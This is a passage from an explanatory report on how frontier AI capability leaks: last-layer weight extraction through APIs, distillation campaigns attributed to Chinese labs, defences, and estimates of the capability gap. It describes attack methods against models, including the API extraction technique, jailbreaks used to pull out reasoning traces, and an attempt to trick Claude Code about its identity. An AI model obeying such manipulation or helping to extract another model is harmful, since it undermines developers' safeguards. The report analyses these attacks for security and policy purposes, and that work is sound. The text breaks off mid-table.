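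*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify where a copy of the weights came from. Watermarks would make a theft easier to prove if the stolen model turned up for sale or behind another company's service, but they would be of little use if the copy never left a government's own network.

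## Copying a model through its API

A cap on outgoing data can't stop competitors from learning from the answers a developer sells. With the right access, they can work out a small and not very useful part of the model's weights. They gain much more by training their own model to imitate the answers. The US government accuses six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

### What the outputs reveal about the weights

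Each time a language model writes a token, it first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The last layer of the network computes these scores with one multiplication:

$$z = W g$$

Here $g$ is a list of $h$ numbers that the rest of the network produces, $z$ is the list of $l$ scores, and $W$ is a table of weights with $l$ rows and $h$ columns. The model's width, $h$, is usually much smaller than its vocabulary. The largest of Meta's original Llama models has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

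The model computes many scores from far fewer numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the third row of $W$ is the sum of the other two. The third score is then always the sum of the first two. Many score lists plotted in three dimensions would all fall on one plane, which would show that the width is two. A real model's scores are likewise confined to an $h$-dimensional part of a much larger space.

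Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to measure commercial models. They collected the scores for many random prompts as the columns of a table $Q$. The rank of $Q$ is the number of columns that are not just combinations of the others, and it can't exceed the width:

$$\operatorname{rank}(Q) = \operatorname{rank}(W H) \le h$$

Here $H$ contains the hidden list $g$ for each prompt. Once there are more prompts than $h$, the rank normally equals $h$. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the rank rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, and further prompts did not increase it.

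The same table gives the weights in $W$, apart from one ambiguity that more prompts can't remove. A network could scramble the numbers in $g$ and unscramble them in the last layer without changing any score, so an attacker can't tell from the scores which version of $W$ the developer has.

Commercial services did not show the full list of scores, but OpenAI and Google let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the chances of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues found that customers could reconstruct the whole list by using the two features together. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models.

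| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers deleted the data they had collected.

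The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest original Llama, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. In the 7-billion-weight version, the share is about 1.9%. The share tends to shrink as models grow because most of the other layers grow roughly with the square of the width. The width gives a competitor a hint about the whole model's size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Their result mattered mainly because nobody had extracted exact weights from a commercial language model before.

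OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The defences the researchers suggested included stopping customers from using both features in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times cheaper, and adding random noise to the scores. Either defence would make the API less useful to customers who adjust token probabilities for legitimate reasons, such as keeping answers to a required format.

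Noise probably hides a model's weights better than its width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), by an independent researcher, repeated the attack on a toy model with a width of 64. The attack found the correct width at every noise level tested, while the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

### Why recovery stops at the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before the last one. The last layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, but the earlier layers transform their inputs in nonlinear ways that simple algebra can't undo.

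Khilar argues that better algebra would not be enough to recover a model's weights, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. In one of the toy models, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a lower table could change together without affecting any output, so an attacker could not learn their true values from any number of prompts.

The 87.5% figure depends heavily on how Khilar built the model. Its inputs used only 8 of the 64 dimensions, so most of the weights had no effect. If the inputs had used 60 dimensions, this kind of freedom would have covered only about 6% of the table. Nobody has proved a similar limit for a full-sized model, though there is also no published method for recovering weights beyond the last layer of one.

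Even a proof that a model's exact weights can't be recovered through its API would do little to reassure the developer, because a competitor who wants the model's abilities could use any other set of weights that always gives the same answers.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without recovering its weights. The copier trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

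In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's complete probabilities. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a request, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the teacher's answer before position $k$. This is the same KL divergence that researchers used to find where in an answer refusal training makes a difference. Here it measures how far the student still is from its teacher.

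A closed model's API doesn't give customers the full probabilities. The copier has only text, and trains the student to make that text likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(i)}_k \mid x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}_{<k}\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of collected answers. Text can be enough because the teacher chooses its words according to its own probabilities. With enough answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ equals $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student, so the same student minimises both.

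Text provides the same information as the full probabilities, but less efficiently. Suppose the teacher would answer a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. The full probabilities show this split at once, while a written answer shows only "yes" or "no". After 1,000 answers, the copier could estimate the 70% to within about three percentage points. In practice nobody asks one question 1,000 times, because a student can learn general patterns from many different questions.

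The kind of text also matters, because a student model trained only on the final answers to difficult problems learns little about how to solve new ones. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each step gives the student something to imitate. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data without these reasoning traces would be very hard to train on.

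Developers of closed models therefore tend to hide the traces from customers. In an earlier Interconnects essay, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using jailbreaks to extract them. He thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation. According to Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026), researchers reported in October 2026 that a flaw had exposed reasoning traces from OpenAI's models.

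### The cost of a billion tokens

Buying a model's answers costs far less than training a frontier model. At the $100 per million output tokens listed for GPT-6 Cyber, a billion tokens would cost $100,000, and ordinary models usually cost much less to use. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, or 780 times as much, and developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The comparison understates the cost of distillation. Someone who spends $100,000 on answers still needs a model to train on them. Training on a billion tokens won't turn a weak student into a frontier model, so the copier must either pay to pretrain a strong one or start from an open-weight model. The later stages of training also need a lot of computing.

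### What the student gains

Distillation is most useful for getting a student model started in a subject where it is weak. Lambert's example is a difficult physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A lab that is behind could collect good solutions from a frontier model and train its own model on them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that data from frontier models is a fairly efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, especially if the lab adds it early.

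The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The student has to learn mostly from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing. A stronger model can supply tasks or grade the attempts, but Lambert says such grading is unreliable and a model like Fable 5 would be too expensive to use for it.

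The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert reports that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have found it very hard to update their methods to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model often works better. Researchers have also seen students get worse after training on a teacher's answers.

Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Beren thinks Chinese labs would not slow down much without access to American models. These are informed judgements, not measurements. A direct test would be to train the same large model with and without the teacher model's answers. No Chinese lab has published such a comparison for its flagship model, and outsiders can't run one without the lab's data.

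A student model isn't necessarily limited to its teacher's level. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. So a model that beats its supposed teacher on some test may still have learned from it.

### Anthropic's report

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

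| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In a typical prompt, the user told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because tens of thousands of similar prompts arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

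Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic detected its campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

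Anthropic's report gives detailed evidence about who sent the queries, but the company did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and it argues in the report that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The report has little direct evidence about how much the answers improved the finished models.

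Lambert tried to estimate the effect from the number of exchanges. At an assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have received roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's dataset for supervised fine-tuning had 20 billion, so this could make a real difference to a model. That many tokens would cost $15 million to $40 million at GPT-6 Cyber's price, which is an upper figure because ordinary Claude models cost less.

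On the same assumption, DeepSeek received between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Lambert thinks the effect on its next model would likely be negligible and that a small team was probably experimenting. That seems reasonable for the activity Anthropic found, but DeepSeek may also have used accounts Anthropic missed, or other companies' models.

Anthropic warns that distilled models probably won't keep Claude's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. The danger varies by subject. Claude's biology classifiers should block many of the answers a copier would need to teach a student model about weapons. But Claude answers requests for programming help, which are mostly harmless, and finding software flaws depends heavily on programming skill. A student model could therefore get better at hacking without its developer ever sending Claude a request that safety classifiers would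 block.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The US government made a similar accusation two months later, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo on 23 April about campaigns to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he blamed actors based mostly in China and said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to extract information.

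In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. Within a week Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

Several AI researchers objected that he had given no evidence. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes some of them calling the accusation "political" and "reckless". They also pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

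Xian counted from Fable 5's return on 1 July, but the model was first released on 9 June and suspended three days later. Moonshot could therefore have started collecting Fable 5's answers 36 days before K3 came out, though it would have had access for less than three weeks of that time. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model shows that a prepared company can start collecting within a day.

Even 36 days is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, so Fable 5's answers are very unlikely to have made a decisive contribution. But that could be enough time to add some of them to the last stages of training, where they may have contributed a little. Lambert thinks the timing means Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3, though its answers could help later models.

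The timing doesn't rule out copying from earlier versions of Claude. Anthropic had already reported 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot by February, and Claude's answers could have helped train K3. So Moonshot may have learned a good deal from Claude even if Kratsios was wrong about Fable.

K3 could have achieved its test results whether or not it had learned partly from Claude. The Information reported that K3 ranked ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said this challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally scored below Fable 5 but above Opus 4.8, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

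Some Chinese models tell users that they are Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's text, since a model trained on another model's answers picks up phrases that appear often in them. This is decent evidence that Claude's text was in the training data, but weaker evidence of a deliberate campaign to collect it, because people also post Claude's answers all over the internet, where any company's data collection may find them.

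### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the most detailed official accusation so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six companies and say that these companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, beginning in late 2024 or earlier, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

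| Company | Period | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini to improve M2's reasoning and programming |
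| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4's coding |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The Z.AI entry follows the summary in Stan (2026), *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also say the companies hid their activity by spreading requests over several providers, switching automatically to another route when one was blocked, and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

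If the agencies' vague figure of "billions of tokens" means fewer than 100 billion, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported would average less than about 6,000 tokens each, below Lambert's range. Either Lambert's assumption is too high or the agencies used "billions" very loosely. The difference matters because five billion tokens would be a quarter of Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset, while 400 billion would be 20 times as much as that dataset.

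The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy goes well beyond the published evidence. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can send millions of requests just to supplement its other training data. The only published count of DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude is also much smaller than the counts for the other two companies.

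### Do the dates work?

The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Most of those models came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. But DeepSeek kept updating both, so the agencies may mean later versions.

| American model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek update it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
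| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

Later versions can therefore explain the whole list, if "V3" includes everything up to V3.2, but the agencies' dates still don't fit. DeepSeek could not have distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", because all three came out later. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say or some models are on the list by mistake.

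The list is also weak evidence about the first R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the list were clearly available in time to be copied for it, and neither writes long reasoning traces. OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek concerned reasoning traces, but the list leaves out OpenAI's o1, which writes long ones and came out a few months before R1.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3 and covers only the computing for the final training run. But buying answers might not have added much. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, even 100 billion tokens would have cost $1 million. The agencies' argument is stronger if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without American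 models.

Moonshot's list also has problems. It includes the same model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have downloaded it and legally trained on its answers.

These mistakes suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened. Anthropic's report supports the basic charge against three of the six companies, though this support may not be fully independent because the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's information. For Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, the public has only the agencies' account of most of the details.

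### China's replies

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said they had no legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory provided no evidence. *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that China also accused Washington of double standards.

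China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded more generally that the country's progress in AI came from technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that this response addressed neither the allegations against particular companies nor the account of how they had disguised their requests. As far as Stan could tell, the companies had not publicly answered those points either.

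The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, and Thinking Machines could legally learn from the model. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing ones.

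The defence that distillation is normal is a good reply to anyone who thinks the technique itself is wrong, but it doesn't excuse fake accounts, or reselling access in a country where the developer doesn't offer it. Breaking a company's terms of use is still not the same as stealing its property, although American officials describe it that way. Lambert notes that many developers have trained on closed models' answers despite such terms, and that the companies have taken no action against the smaller developers.

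American AI companies are also in an awkward position to complain about copying. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

### Defences against distillation

The three agencies recommend better detection, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers. Anthropic was already working on all three measures. It has built classifiers to detect distillation in its traffic, including attempts to get Claude to write out its reasoning for use as training data. One of DeepSeek's methods was to give Claude a finished answer and ask it to reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

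Detection has to work across accounts. The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a whole business. Copiers can respond by using each account less, but they then need more accounts. If Anthropic could ban every account after 100 suspicious exchanges, 16 million exchanges would require 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. Copying would be slower and more expensive, but still possible.

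Sharing information helps because a copier may use Claude, GPT and Gemini at the same time, and each developer sees only the traffic to its own models. Anthropic passes technical details to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had often used to gain access.

Changing the answers is more controversial. If the developer secretly gives a suspected copier slightly worse answers, the student model learns from bad data, and the copier may not find out until it has paid for the training. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken Fable 5's help with building rival models caused an outcry for much the same reason. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't affect legitimate customers,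 but it has published no figures showing that this is possible. The agencies report that copiers already test the quality of the answers they get to detect such measures.

Some answers, such as a clear explanation of a difficult programming problem, are useful both to customers and as training data for copiers, and no filter can separate the two uses. Hiding the model's reasoning traces makes its output somewhat less useful to copiers, but it also gives honest users less to check when the model makes a mistake.

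Lambert doubts that developers can fully prevent distillation while they sell API access. He thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect, and that a developer seriously worried about copying could offer its best models only inside its own products. That would make bulk collection of outputs harder, but the developer would lose the customers who build on the API. Lambert doesn't expect any leading lab to do this.

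Developers already limit access to their most dangerous models. Anthropic introduced vetting for Mythos 5 to prevent hacking, but it also protects the model against distillation, because a company without access can't collect the model's answers in bulk. Fable 5 has no such protection, so Anthropic has to rely on spotting copiers among its paying customers. Even if it caught all of them, they could still train on answers from the best open-weight models, which are now good enough for many purposes and don't require a fake account.

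## How other labs reach the same capability

A lab can also match a rival's model without stealing its weights or copying its answers. It needs chips, data and skilled people, but it usually faces less uncertainty than the first lab did. The first lab does not control the second model's guardrails, so its own guardrails can restrict access to a capability only until another lab develops the same one.

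### Why the second lab has an easier job

The first lab to try a new method doesn't know whether it will work and has to pay for the attempts that fail. Once it announces a working model, its competitors know that the same capability is achievable with something like current methods. That makes it much easier to justify spending a hundred million dollars to reach it.

Competitors often learn much more than that. Researchers publish papers, and companies that release open-weight models usually describe how they trained them. Staff move between companies and take their experience with them, which is legal as long as they don't take trade secrets. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies are based in California, which doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Over time, chips also do more computing for the same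 money, and researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

If the cost of training a model to a given level halves every $d$ months, the cost after $t$ months is

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/d}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost at the start. According to RAND's report on securing algorithmic insights, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months in language models from 2012 to 2023. Two years contain three such halvings, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million.

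RAND takes the eight months from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, which puts the plausible range at about 5 to 14 months. After two years, the $100 million run would cost $3.6 million at the low end of that range and $30 million at the high end. RAND also gives a more recent figure, a gain of about three times a year, citing 2025 work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. That makes $d$ about 7.6 months and the cost after two years $11 million, so the newer estimate hardly changes the result.

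Cheaper computing lowers the cost further. If it halved the price of each calculation every 30 months, the two rates would combine as

$$\frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{30}$$

which gives a halving time of 6.3 months and a cost of about $7 million after two years.

These figures are rough guides for current models. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, but many recent gains in programming and mathematics come from reinforcement learning, which has a much shorter track record. The formula also covers only the final training run, as does DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million. RAND cites analysts who put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

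### A past capability, not parity

The formula gives the price of matching a level that the leader has already reached. A lab with a budget of $B$ has to wait

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{C_0}{B}$$

before it can afford the leader's $100 million run. With $12.5 million, the wait is 24 months. The leader doesn't stand still in that time. RAND reports that the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year while algorithms have become about three times as efficient, so the leader's effective computing grows about 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. The small lab ends up with the equivalent of a two-year-old model.

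A model two years behind the leader may still be good enough to do harm. If a model can help with a dangerous laboratory procedure today, an equally good model will be able to help with it in two years. Hacking is different because defenders can use the two years to find and repair the flaws that such a model would exploit.

A lab has to spend much more to follow the leader closely. With an eight-month halving time, staying eight months behind takes half the leader's spending, and staying four months behind takes 71%. DeepSeek seems to have done far better than that. RAND describes its V3 and R1 models as competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, despite using about a tenth of the computing and budget. At the average rate, a tenfold saving would take about 27 months, but V3 came out only seven months after GPT-4o. Unusually good engineering, learning from other labs'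 models, and spending that the comparison leaves out probably all contributed to the difference.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They range from a short prompting tip to a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. The large ones are somewhat protected by their size, but RAND found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

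A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop ideas from leaking, because a page of text describing a method takes up only about 3 kilobytes, and an employee can remember what it says. Developers can keep weights on a few closely watched servers, but ideas are also in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Engineers usually have to understand a method to use it, so a company can't keep it from everyone who might reveal it.

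Outsiders can work out some ideas without any leak. RAND's example is the concept of reasoning models, which anyone could see from how the first ones behaved.

RAND consulted 20 experts in AI and security around a workshop in May 2025. The resulting study lists 44 ways to obtain an idea, most of them carried over from RAND's earlier study of weight theft. The six additions include coaxing information out of employees, learning it from former employees and looking over someone's shoulder. The experts considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal too much at a conference or a party.

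RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know a whole method. The two highest of its five security levels would also require isolated rooms and government-standard vetting, and would restrict researchers' travel and communication. These measures slow research, because researchers often make progress by discussing each other's problems. If only one company adopted them, it might protect its ideas but lose its lead to competitors.

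Stolen weights can be run immediately, but a stolen training method can be more useful later because it can improve every model its new owner trains. Using the method still takes computing power, data and good engineers, so it is mainly a danger in the hands of other well-equipped labs and states. A criminal group would usually get much more from the weights.

### The Linwei Ding case

At least one theft of AI trade secrets has gone to trial. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking confidential files. He had uploaded them to a personal account over about a year while still working at Google. According to the Justice Department, he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies at the time, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of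 stealing trade secrets.

The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. A company could use this knowledge for many generations of models.

The Ding case is weaker evidence about how much theft helps competitors. Nothing public connects Ding's files to a leading Chinese model, and a new company would have needed a lot of money and hardware to use them. The case is also little help in estimating how often ideas leak, because copying files left records that investigators could find, while describing a method to someone over dinner would not.

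### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and compares when each country's best model reached a given score. It finds that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap is shorter for open-weight models from any country. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that they have been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January 2026. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months.

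Government testers at CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, released in June, as probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) quotes an estimate for hacking alone by the UK's AI Security Institute, based partly on 70 tests of narrow skills.

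| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, quoted by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

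The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to be catching up in hacking. Clark adds that the gap is somewhat longer on exercises where a model must carry out a long attack by itself.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in showing that American models are ahead. But its estimates are close to those of the British institute and Epoch, so bias probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

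A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The average gap between open and closed models was eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates that the frontier rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. The leaders gained them in about four, which suggests that they were moving faster in 2026. If the leaders speed up, a follower can stay four months behind while the gap in ability grows.

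### Scores that flatter the followers

Some comparisons show almost no gap between the best American and Chinese models. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference at 2.7%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October.

A small gap in scores can hide a much larger one in ability if the test is easy. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model a rating $\theta$. The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing. For models A and B attempting the same task,

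$$\frac{\text{odds for A}}{\text{odds for B}} = 10^{(\theta_A - \theta_B)/400}$$

CAISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, which means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek's model solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.6% of the time, and the two would look nearly equal.

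The actual results follow this pattern. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Developers also choose which results to publish. The results DeepSeek chose made V4 Pro look about as good as models released two months earlier, but CAISI, which chose its tests in advance, found it closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished software test. Training for well-known benchmarks, or accidentally including their questions in the training data, can raise a model's scores on those benchmarks but not on a test that nobody outside the agency has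 seen.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on competition mathematics, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December. R1 scored slightly lower than o1 on difficult science questions, at 71.5% against 75.7%.

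OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning made o1 better at reasoning, and that the model's results improved with more training and more time to think. It did not release the details of the method or the model's reasoning traces. DeepSeek therefore knew roughly which approach to try, but its engineers still had to make it work.

DeepSeek's report on R1 also describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned by attempting problems and being rewarded mainly for correct answers. R1-Zero saw no worked examples of reasoning during this training, but its score on the mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek also used o1's outputs, but the R1-Zero result suggests that a lab with a strong base model could get most of the improvement without them.

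DeepSeek then published R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model, so other labs no longer had to work from OpenAI's hints. The secrecy around o1 had delayed the spread of its method by about four months.

### From Fable 5 to Kimi K3

The gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 looks even shorter, at about five weeks. That is too little time to train a model of K3's size, so the two companies must have been working largely at the same time, even if Moonshot learned from Claude's answers.

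K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, had also not fully caught up. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

The gap was much wider in hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers asked K3 to exploit 41 software flaws and to attack a simulated company network. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

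| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
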